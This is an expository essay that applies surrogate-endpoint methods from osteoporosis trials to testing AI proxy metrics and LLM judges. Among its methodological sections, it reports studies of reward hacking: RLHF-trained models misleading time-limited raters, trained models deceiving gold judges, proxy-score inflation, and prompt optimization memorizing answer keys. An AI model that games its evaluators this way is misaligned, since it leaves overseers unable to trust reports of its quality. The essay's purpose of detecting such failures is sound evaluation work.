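The SABRE project has collected individual patient data from osteoporosis trials to test whether bone density can replace fractures as the endpoint. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, analyzed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. The 24-month results come from 14 or 15 of these trials, because not all of them measured hip density at that point.

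| Type of fracture | Trials | Participants | R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 14 | 70,447 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Non-vertebral | 15 | 81,496 | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 14 | 80,502 | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |

The threshold is the difference between the drug and placebo groups in average percentage change in total hip density. A drug that raises density by 2 percentage points more than a placebo would be expected to reduce vertebral fractures, but it might not reduce hip fractures.

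The evidence is good for vertebral fractures, whose R² exceeds the 0.65 that Vilaca and colleagues mention as a suggested target. The R² for hip fractures is well below 0.65, and because the 14 trials included only 837 hip fractures, its interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 0.65. The thresholds are also uncertain. The vertebral threshold is a density gain of 1.43 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.31 to 2.46 percent. Exceeding a threshold predicts only some benefit, and a regulator who wanted a 30 percent reduction in vertebral fractures would need a density gain of about 3.0 percent.

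With density measured at 12 months, the thresholds are lower, at 0.84 percent for vertebral fractures and 1.76 percent for hip fractures, because density has had less time to change. A threshold for one interval therefore can't be applied to another. R² also falls, to 0.59 for vertebral fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures, so the lower thresholds don't make the earlier measurement a better surrogate.

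The FDA (2025) qualified total hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint on December 19, 2025. The endpoint is the percentage change in density from the start of treatment to 24 months, measured by a type of X-ray scan called DXA. Drug developers can use it instead of fractures in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. The decision covers new treatments for postmenopausal women who have osteoporosis and are at risk of fracture. The announcement sets no minimum change.

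The commentary *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, October 2026) calls the decision a major advance but lists several limits. The decision doesn't establish that a change in an individual woman's bone density predicts whether she will have a fracture, because SABRE compared averages across trials. Density doesn't measure everything that makes bones strong, and it can't replace safety checks. A drug with a truly new mechanism may need further evidence.

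Kawaguchi also warns against treating everything that density doesn't explain as "bone quality". Some of it comes from falls and measurement error.

### Whether more density always means fewer fractures

The bone results show that drugs with larger effects on density tended to prevent more fractures. They are much weaker evidence that this holds however far density rises.

When a trial tested several doses, Vilaca and colleagues usually combined them into one treatment group. In two trials of the drug risedronate, they used only the higher dose because the trials had stopped following patients on the lower dose early. Nearly every comparison is therefore between a drug and a placebo. Comparing higher and lower doses of the same drug would be closer to the gradient that Bradford Hill looked for. Pooling can hide cases where a higher dose raises bone density more but prevents fewer fractures.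 Suppose a low dose raises density by 2 percent and prevents 40 percent of fractures, while a high dose raises it by 6 percent and prevents none. If the groups are equal in size, the pooled result is a 4 percent gain in density and 20 percent fewer fractures, which makes the drug look moderately useful.

Vilaca and colleagues also fitted a straight line between the density gain and the logarithm of the fracture ratio. A straight line can't change direction, so fitting one assumes the shape of the relationship instead of testing it. Few trials had large gains, too. At 12 months, the gain was below 3.67 percent in every trial except one, in which the drug romosozumab raised density by 6.02 percent. Excluding that trial raised the vertebral R² from 0.59 to 0.64, so the association didn't depend on it.

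A follow-up analysis, *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025), offers better evidence about large gains. It examined three trials in which patients took a bone-building drug followed by one that slows bone loss. Density rose by 3.8, 4.3 and 5.5 percent at 24 months, exceeding the thresholds derived from other trials. Vertebral fractures fell significantly in all three, with odds ratios of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.26. The trial with the smallest gain used another effective drug as its control, so these figures don't form a clean dose-response curve. Still, they are evidence that, for drugs of this kind, the relationship between density and fractures doesn't reverse at gains below about 5.5 percent.

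The same article's list of 22 trials includes none of fluoride, the best-known example of a drug that raised bone density without making bones less likely to break.

### The fluoride trials

Doctors had given fluoride to people with osteoporosis for decades before researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a controlled trial in 1990. For four years, 202 women with osteoporosis took either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. *Fluoride Exposure and Risk of Bone Fracture*, a chapter of a National Research Council review, summarizes the results. Fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and by 12 percent in the femoral neck, near the top of the thighbone, but lowered it by 4 percent in a forearm bone. It didn't significantly reduce vertebral fractures. The fluoride group had 72 non-vertebral fractures, including incomplete ones, compared with 24 in the placebo group.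 Six of the 72 were hip fractures, compared with one in the placebo group, though these numbers are small.

A rule based on bone density would probably have favored fluoride. Even if only half of the 12 percent rise came in the first two years, that half would be almost twice SABRE's threshold for hip fractures. The comparison is rough because the threshold is for the total hip, while the rise was measured at the femoral neck.

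The Mayo Clinic researchers later ran what was in effect a binned dose-response test of density itself. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) sorted the years of observation into ten equal groups by spinal density and calculated the vertebral fracture rate in each. The rate fell to 24 fractures per 100 person-years as average density increased from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimeter, but it was 52 in the group with an average density of 1.6. Density would have appeared to be a working surrogate if the test had covered only densities up to 1.2.

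In a further analysis, fractures became less common as density increased, except when density had risen quickly or the amount of fluoride in the blood had gone up a lot. Two women with the same density could therefore have different fracture risks depending on how they had reached it, which Prentice's first condition rules out. But these comparisons are observational. The researchers had reduced the dose for 54 of the 101 women on fluoride because of side effects, so the women on high and low doses may have differed in other ways.

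Riggs and colleagues thought that lower doses might prevent some fractures. A French trial of 50 mg a day offers a little support, since the fluoride group had fewer vertebral fractures in the second year. But Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, combined 11 trials with 1,429 participants and found no clear benefit. After four years, fluoride had raised spinal density by 16.1 percentage points more than the control treatments. The relative risk was 0.90 for vertebral fractures (interval 0.71 to 1.14) and 1.85 for non-vertebral fractures. The increase in non-vertebral fractures was largest at high doses.

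Fluoride shows why a new kind of drug needs other checks before anyone trusts its effect on bone density, though it doesn't refute the SABRE results for the drugs that SABRE studied. Vilaca and colleagues expect that regulators may ask for bone biopsies and for laboratory studies showing that denser bone is still stronger. Biopsies might have caught the problem with fluoride. In another American trial, they revealed mineralization defects in 17 percent of the women on fluoride and none of the controls.

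### Training methods in the role of treatments

To test an AI proxy this way, a developer can treat each training method as a drug and the starting model as the placebo group. The developer measures how much each method raises the proxy score and how much it raises gold-labeled quality on the same prompts. With a dozen methods, the developer can plot one point for each, fit a line and draw prediction limits. Those limits could also be used to set the smallest meaningful gain in proxy score.

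Prentice's first condition also applies to proxy metrics, and it is easier to check here than in medicine. Outputs with the same score should have the same average quality whether they come from the starting model or the trained one. Suppose every output scores either 5 or 8. Before training, 20 percent of outputs score 8. Of those, 80 percent are correct, compared with 50 percent of the outputs that score 5, so 56 percent of all outputs are correct. Training then triples the share that score 8. If the condition held, 68 percent of all outputs would now be correct. But if only 60 percent of the trained model's outputs that score 8 are correct, the overall figure is still 56 percent, and training has raised the average score without improving quality. A developer can detect this by taking a few hundred outputs that scored 8 from each model and labeling them as correct or incorrect.

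Best-of-n automatically meets the condition for each prompt. Training can produce new kinds of output that get the same score, as fluoride produced a different kind of dense bone, so it may not meet the condition.

Repairing low-scoring outputs before release corresponds to follow-up treatment in a clinical trial. After repairs, two models with very different scores may deliver equally good work. To measure what training did, the tester has to label the outputs before anyone repairs them.

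Stijven and Gilbert point out that the medical method treats the trials as a random sample from a population of possible trials, and that the results can't in principle be extended to a trial outside that population, such as one of a vaccine with a very different mechanism of action. This is the method's main weakness, and it is more serious for AI because developers change their training methods all the time, and a new method may exploit a fault in the proxy that earlier ones didn't. A dozen training runs may also provide less information than a dozen trials. SABRE's vertebral result comes from 14 trials of 11 drugs, whereas a developer's runs often share a starting model, prompts and a reward model, so they are likely to share faults.

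Assuming a linear relationship is also riskier for AI proxies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model thousands of times to raise its score, whereas a drug changes bone density through its biology, and nobody adjusts the molecule that way to get a higher reading. Quality is therefore especially likely to fall among the methods that raise the score most.

Developers, however, don't have to pool doses. They can label outputs from copies of the model saved throughout each run, which gives a curve for each method instead of a single point. In the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, quality rose until about step 200 and then fell by 21 points. Averaging all the copies from that run, as the bone researchers averaged doses, would have hidden the peak and the fall.

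## When a passing or failing result misleads

Averaging over saved copies of a model can hide a fall in quality. Pooling easy and hard prompts can also hide one, as in the best-of-n example, where the two kinds had separate score ranges. The same reversal can happen when easy and hard prompts both get every score. Suppose a proxy has three score levels.

| Score | Quality on easy prompts | Quality on hard prompts | Share of easy prompts | Pooled quality |
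|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.60 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.30 | 90% | 0.75 |

Quality falls as the score rises for both easy and hard prompts, but the pooled curve rises because most high scores go to easy prompts. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Drawing a separate curve for each group reveals the problem, as does weighting the groups equally at every score, which gives 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. If each prompt has several answers, the tester can subtract the prompt's average score and average quality from those of each answer and plot the differences. This removes the effect of difficulty without anyone having to define difficulty.

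Pooling easy and hard prompts can also make a good proxy fail the test. If quality rose with the score in both groups but the judge was stricter on easy prompts, the pooled curve could fall from 0.75 to 0.45.

The pooled curve is still the right one for applying a single cutoff to the same mix of prompts. Accepting only high scores in the table gives an average quality of 0.75. But if the mix shifted until every high-scoring output came from a hard prompt, that average would fall to 0.30.

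Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of pooling answers to different prompts, using an AI judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, of the 0.47. Picking the answer the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved 21 percent of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have.

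Confidence scores have the same weakness. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. This figure was 0.78 and 0.89 on two easier sets of medical questions. On the hardest set, the best of five models reached only 0.61, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have the higher confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) calculates calibration separately for each subject and then averages the results, so that easy subjects can't hide poor calibration in hard ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead held difficulty constant, and a new confidence score's advantage over the model's stated confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05.

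### Scores with a different scale for each query

Even without a reversal, a score of 2 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 2 on another. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in search, where an AI judge rates how relevant documents are to a query. The judge compared documents for the same query in groups of ten, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into a score for each document. These scores have no common zero across queries, so the best of a bad set of documents can score as high as an excellent document for another query.

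To put the queries on one scale, the judge also answered five yes/no questions about every document, ranging from whether it was on topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. The researchers then used item response theory, the method from educational testing, to fit two numbers for each query:

calibrated score = τ × raw score + α.

They chose τ and α so that documents with equal calibrated scores would be equally likely to pass each question, whatever the query. In one collection, τ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90 percent of queries, so a one-point gap in raw score could mean three times as much on one query as on another.

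The researchers compared the scores with grades from 46 people who hadn't seen them. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. It also cut the calibration error, measured against the judge's own yes/no answers, from 0.371 to 0.017. Measured against the human grades, the error after calibration was 0.054. The graders answered questions similar to those the judge answered, which probably helped the agreement.

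Because τ is always positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query. A team therefore needs calibration only if it compares scores across queries, for example by using the same cutoff for every query.

### Gold labels that share the proxy's bias

Suppose 80 percent of the answers with middling scores are correct, but only 70 percent of the answers with top scores are, and the top-scoring answers sound more confident. Human raters accept 95 percent of the correct answers in both groups, but they accept 20 percent of the wrong answers in the middle group and 65 percent in the top group. Overall, they accept 80 percent of the middling answers and 86 percent of the top ones. Measured quality rises by 6 percentage points from the middle group to the top group, while true quality falls by 10. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make the wrong result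 look more certain.

The tester can correct this by checking a sample from each bin with a slower and better method, such as review by experts with no time limit. If raters accept a share m of all answers in a bin, a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the true share correct is (m − f)/(t − f). For the top bin, that is (0.86 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65) = 0.70. The tester has to estimate t and f separately for each bin, because using the middle bin's values for the top bin would give 0.88 instead of 0.70.

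In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models against rewards meant to imitate human approval, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose from 41 to 65 percent in one of the two story experiments and from 30 to 48 percent for programs.

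Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the human study.

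The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But the raters did approve more of the wrong outputs, so time-limited human approval would have been a bad gold label for those outputs, however they were produced.

In a newer study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged AI answers, half of them correct, to difficult science and math problems. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates below follow from the study's published accuracy figures.

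| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. That may be too strong, because these explanations raised acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the differences for wrong answers could also be due to chance. Still, showing raters the case against an answer is an easy precaution.

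The labeling task can introduce bias too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed AI-suggested labels, and those who had to correct every label they rejected accepted more wrong labels. Having people label outputs from scratch is safer.

AI gold models have similar problems, especially if they come from the same data as the proxy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against a proxy could also deceive the gold judge that had labeled the proxy's training data.

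Using judges from different companies helps less if their errors are still correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, taking the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9 percent of cases.

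A judge from another model family is still a useful check on a particular result. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that improved by 0.069 according to judges from its own model family. A judge from another company put the gain at 0.129 on the same 12 tasks, so favoritism by the original judges can't explain the improvement. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a judge's errors can depend on which version it grades, so a judge that works well on one model may not work on the next.

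### Random errors in gold labels

Random mistakes do much less damage than shared bias, but their effect depends on which curve the tester draws. Suppose a proxy is perfect, so its score always equals the quality. Of 800 outputs, half have a quality of 4 and half have a quality of 6. The gold label is right half the time, 2 points too high a quarter of the time and 2 points too low a quarter of the time.

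The quality-by-score curve is still correct. Outputs that score 4 have labels of 2, 4 and 6, which average 4, and outputs that score 6 have labels that average 6. The errors only make the averages less precise.

Grouping the same outputs by gold label gives a different picture.

| Gold label | Outputs with quality 4 | Outputs with quality 6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 4.00 |
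| 4 | 200 | 100 | 4.67 |
| 6 | 100 | 200 | 5.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 6.00 |

The average score now rises by only a third of a point for each point of measured quality, so a perfect proxy looks sluggish. In general, random errors multiply the slope by

(variance of true quality)/(variance of true quality + variance of the errors),

which is 1/(1 + 2) here. If two people label each output independently, the correlation between their labels estimates this factor, and dividing the slope by it recovers the true slope. A ladder of deliberately damaged outputs avoids the problem if people have confirmed the order of its steps.

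Random errors in pass/fail labels flatten the quality-by-score curve, though random rating errors generally leave it unbiased. The curve flattens because errors can only lower the labels of correct outputs and raise those of wrong ones. If raters get 10 percent of labels wrong at random, a bin with 90 percent correct outputs appears to have 82 percent, while a bin with 50 percent is unaffected. The curve keeps its direction but loses a fifth of its slope, so a real dip of 10 points appears as 8.

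This all assumes that the errors are unrelated to the score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that disagreements between raters often follow a pattern, and considers whether labels shift with a rater's state during the work. For example, if raters grade outputs in order of score, fatigue could bend the curve at one end. Shuffling the outputs prevents this.

### Length and other third factors

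Suppose 60 percent of short answers and 80 percent of long ones are good, whatever their score. If long answers make up 20, 50 and 80 percent of the outputs at three increasing score levels, the share of good answers rises from 64 to 70 to 76 percent. The proxy passes the test even though its score tracks only length. It may still work for filtering existing answers, because high-scoring answers are more often good, but training on the score could only make answers longer.

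One way to remove the effect is to compare only answers of similar length. In the example, the curve would then be flat at 60 percent for short answers and 80 percent for long ones. But this can underrate a good proxy. A complete proof is often longer than one that skips steps, so comparing only proofs of equal length would hide the proxy's ability to detect missing steps.

Randomizing length avoids that problem. The tester picks half the answers at random, pads them with sentences that add nothing, and has the judge score all the answers. Any difference beyond chance between the two halves' average scores is due to the padding. If the raters also grade the padded answers higher, the gold labels have the same fault.

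Length isn't always the main cause of an inflated proxy score. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two reward models and measured how far the proxy score rose beyond the gold score. They then removed one feature at a time from the outputs and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the excess in one pairing of language model and reward model, but at most 4 percent under the other reward model.

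The researchers linked another 14 to 30 percent to length, but they estimated this by comparing outputs of different lengths instead of editing them, and the estimate overlaps with formatting. The gold models usually gave more credit for closing summaries than the proxies did, although one might expect a flawed proxy to overrate them.

The reward models also scored outputs from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high. This bias barely changed as n grew to 256, so it mainly affects comparisons between models from different families.

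A third factor, the quality of the models being compared, also affects measurements of how much judges favor their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that a common measure of this favoritism correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability. When they held the family of the judged model fixed and compared different judges, the judges still favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

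### Rare failures behind a good average

Suppose ordinary outputs average 7.0 in quality at middling proxy scores and 7.5 at top scores. Severe failures, with a quality of 0, make up 0.1 percent of the middle-scoring outputs and 2 percent of the top-scoring ones. Average quality still rises from 6.99 to 7.35, although severe failures are 20 times as common.

A tester who cares about rare failures needs a separate curve for how often they occur, which takes many labels. If n outputs contain no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. After 300 outputs with no failure, the rate could still be 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such outputs.

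Gold labels can hide failures even before anyone averages them. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow that rule. They had five AI judges check each sentence of the summaries in four public datasets, then scored each summary by either its lowest verdict or the average. On two datasets, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average than with the lowest for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

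Errors by the AI judges could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm changes the lowest verdict more than the average. The researchers checked the judges by hand and found their error rates low enough to rule this out. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported. A metric that overlooks an isolated error can therefore agree with the human labels better than one that catches it. Asking people to label each sentence, then applying the strict rule, avoids this problem.

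The result also depends on the choice of test prompts. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, average gold scores leveled off during training but never fell by more than 0.10 standard deviations. Yet one kind of model dropped from 35 percent to 2 percent correct on a set of factual questions, because it had learned to explain how to look up the answers instead of giving them. The researchers found this drop only by asking those questions separately.

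### Gold sets that people use too often

A developer who repeatedly adjusts a proxy and checks it on the same gold labels may improve it only on those labels. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a judge's prompt on the same 200 cases, and each version's true accuracy is 80 percent. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 2.8 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring prompt would appear to be about 85 percent accurate. Similar prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

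Automatic methods for improving prompts can copy answers into the prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the best prompt for the research assistant contained material memorized from the answer key. The study therefore also tested prompts on 100 new tasks, where the original prompt scored 0.684, the best prompt 0.767, and a handwritten version without the memorized material 0.731. Testing on new tasks was necessary to show that the improvement was largely real.

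A developer can check a judge by setting aside gold cases on topics not used to adjust it, then using them once, after all adjustments are finished. Cases on the same topics are a weaker check because the judge's prompt may now include facts about those topics.

### Good proxies that fail

A plateau at the top may only mean that scores have reached the end of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two AI judges gave most solutions to research-level math problems scores near 10 out of 10, while two others used much more of the scale. A judge like the first two can't pick the best solution, but it might still screen out terrible ones.

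Sometimes the judge can detect differences that its scores don't record. Landesberg's judge gave tied scores to 60 percent of a set of answer pairs. When it compared the two answers in each pair directly, ties fell to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. Some deliberately easy pairs inflate the 61 percent, but the scoring format evidently caused much of the problem.

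The gold labels may also be worse than the proxy. Schmidt and colleagues compared their calibrated scores with the yes/no relevance labels from standard search benchmarks. When their human graders found one document useful and another not, the calibrated scores ranked the useful one first 91 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the benchmark labels (counting ties as half). The graders also found that 37.5 percent of the documents with a positive label were not useful. A tester who treated those labels as the truth would have blamed the proxy for many of the labels' mistakes.

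A good proxy can also fail when there are too few labels, either because of chance dips or because the test requires a significant rise at every step. If the intervals are wide, the result is "undecided".

Some quantities are best at a middle value. Suppose explanations with detail scores of 2, 5 and 8 satisfy 50, 80 and 60 percent of readers. Detail fails the test, and that result is correct if anyone plans to maximize it. But the score is still informative, and its distance from 5 is a better proxy. Explanations at a distance of 0 satisfy 80 percent of readers, while those at a distance of 3 satisfy 55 percent if scores of 2 and 8 are equally common. The tester should confirm the peak on new labels and look for groups with different peaks. If beginners prefer a 7 and experts a 3, aiming for 5 may satisfy neither group.

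*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that some errors in a proxy have almost no effect on training and that others make true quality rise faster than training on true quality itself would. A dip among existing outputs therefore doesn't prove that training will fail.

### Whether a flawed test still beats a correlation

Nearly all these errors affect a correlation too. Pooling, biased raters and reused labels can all inflate it, and it can't reveal a dip at the top of the range even when the labels are perfect. This is a good argument for drawing the curve if the curve and the correlation come from the same labels and enough of those labels fall in the part of the range that people will use. The tester can always calculate the correlation as well, so drawing the curve loses no information.

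The argument for a dose-response test is weaker when labels are scarce. With 50 labels, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, which is precise enough to show that the proxy isn't useless. Splitting the same labels into five bins gives each bin's pass rate a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the shape of the curve is mostly noise.

A well-designed correlation can also be more informative than a badly designed curve. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the pooled curve rises steadily, but the correlation within each group is negative. The within-group correlation is more useful than the pooled curve to someone choosing among answers to the same prompt.

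If the gold labels share the proxy's bias, the dose-response curve has no advantage over a single number. It may even do more harm, because a smooth rise across ten bins looks more convincing. A tester who has only a few more hours of expert time should usually use them to recheck the labels of the highest-scoring outputs.

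## Setting limits on the proxy from the test result

A proxy whose curve dips at the top can still be useful within limits. Suppose a user draws 16 outputs from the gamed judge's pool, where outputs scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 have average qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 0.67. The user could choose one of the 16 in three ways.

| Rule | Expected quality with 16 draws | Limit as draws increase |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 1.47 | 0.67 |
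| Treat 3 and 4 as tied, and pick at random between them | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Discard every 4, then take the highest score left | 1.97 | 2.00 |

With the tie rule, at least one draw scores 3 or 4 in 98.1 percent of cases (1 − 0.78¹⁶), and those outputs have an average quality of 1.82. Otherwise the pick almost always has a quality of 1. The expected quality is 0.981 × 1.82 + 0.019 × 1 = 1.80. With the discard rule, at least one draw scores 3 in 96.6 percent of cases, so the expected quality is 0.966 × 2 + 0.034 × 1 = 1.97. Both rules do better than taking the highest score from fewer draws, where expected quality peaks at 1.57 with n = 9.

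Discarding the 4s makes sense here even if the tester isn't sure that the dip is real. If all the 4s had a quality of 2, taking the highest score would give a quality of 1.98, so discarding them would lower quality by less than 0.02. If the dip is real, discarding them raises quality by 0.50. The possible loss is small because there are plenty of 3s to choose from.

The discard rule fails once a model trains against it. If a 4 earns no reward, training rewards the model for toning down its air of authority until the judge gives a 3. Suppose that after training, 300 of 1,000 outputs score 1, 300 score 2 and 400 score 3, but half of the 3s are worthless. The average quality at a score of 3 is now 1, so the discard rule gives 1.00 instead of 1.97, and more draws don't help. The tie rule is no safer for training, because a worthless 4 gets as much reward as a good 3.

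### What recalibration can and cannot fix

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of the quality at that score. A strictly rising conversion changes the scale but not the order, so a user who picks the highest converted score is still following the first rule. Isotonic regression pools bins that are out of order and gives 0, 1, 1.82 and 1.82. The last two values are equal, so the tie rule applies. Raw bin averages rank a score of 4 below a score of 2, which has practically the same effect as discarding the 4s.

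But no conversion of the score can separate the 10 good outputs that score 4 from the 20 worthless ones, because all 30 get the same new value. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, state this limit exactly. For a stated probability S and an outcome Y that is 1 or 0,

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

C is the true chance of success given only the score, and Q is the true chance given everything the scorer could observe. Suppose half the answers have a 90 percent chance of being correct and half have a 10 percent chance, but the model scores them all at 50 percent. The first term, miscalibration, is 0. The second, the information lost in reducing an answer to a score, is 0.16, and the third, the remaining uncertainty, is 0.09. Recalibration can reduce only the first term. Reducing the second requires a different score, perhaps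 from another judge or from comparing answers side by side.

In Landesberg's best-of-n tests, isotonic recalibration raised five judges' overall correlation with the gold scores by an average of 23 percent, but the share of the possible improvement they achieved barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points. Adding answer length to the recalibration raised that share by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but made the judges order fewer pairs correctly.

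Isotonic regression is also least reliable at the ends of the scale, where *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) warns that it tends to overfit. If the highest-scoring answer happens to be correct, the fitted curve ends at 100 percent, however weak the evidence. A tester can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of labels in the top bin. *Calibration in Context* (2026) smooths the flat stretches by drawing straight lines between the middles of the merged bins, which keeps more of the original ranking. This is sensible if noise caused the merge, but if quality really fell as the score rose, it can restore an order that the labels contradict.

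### Quantile matching for judge scores

Quantile matching, a classical method from educational testing, gives a judge's scores the same distribution as human ratings. For each judge score, the tester finds the share of outputs with that score or a lower one, then looks up the human rating at the same point in the human distribution:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(old score)),

where F_J and F_H are the cumulative distributions of judge and human scores.

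The gamed judge gives 48 percent of outputs a 1, 78 percent at most a 2, and 97 percent at most a 3. The experts give 50 percent a 0 and 80 percent at most a 1. The judge's scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore become 0, 1, 2 and 2. The new scores have almost the same distribution as the experts' grades (480, 300 and 220 outputs, compared with 500, 300 and 200). But the outputs that scored 4 are now assigned a quality of 2, three times their real average. The calculation can't detect a dip because it doesn't match each output's score to its expert grade.

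Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared a version of this method that updates after each new label with other ways of calibrating AI judges. Across four judges and five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5, quantile matching ranked first overall among 17 methods. It reduced the median error by 31 percent, to 0.53 points, but the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after calibration. The method is therefore useful for reporting scores on a human scale, but it won't help a judge pick better answers.

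Calibrating a judge takes few labels. Across all the methods that updated as labels arrived, the error was typically 5 to 6 percent above the lowest in the same run after 200 labels, and about 9 percent above it after 100. One or two hundred labels are enough to set the scale, but far too few to test for a dip of 8 points, which takes about 350 labels in each of two bins. No method worked well on the dataset in which each question had its own grading criteria, so Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate conversion for each kind of task.

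### The smallest gain worth acting on

Even where the curve rises, people may not see an improvement when the score increases slightly. The minimum meaningful gain is the smallest score difference at which people reliably see one. It is similar to the surrogate threshold effect in medicine, but uses people's judgments instead of patients' outcomes.

The idea comes from machine translation. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had rated. For each size of difference in metric score, they took the 300 pairs whose differences were closest to that size and counted how often the metric and the people preferred the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve to these agreement rates. The table gives the results for BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and CometKiwi, a neural network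 that scores translations without one.

| Agreement with people | Difference needed in BLEU | Difference needed in CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

A significance test can't replace these thresholds, because with enough test sentences almost any difference becomes significant, even one that people wouldn't notice. But the thresholds depend on whether the systems being compared are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human judgments about 90 percent of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55 percent of the time when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether a gain from 20 to 21 means as much as one from 60 to 61, which it won't for a proxy that levels off near the top. Because their fitted curve can only rise,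 a tester who copies the method should also look at the raw agreement rates.

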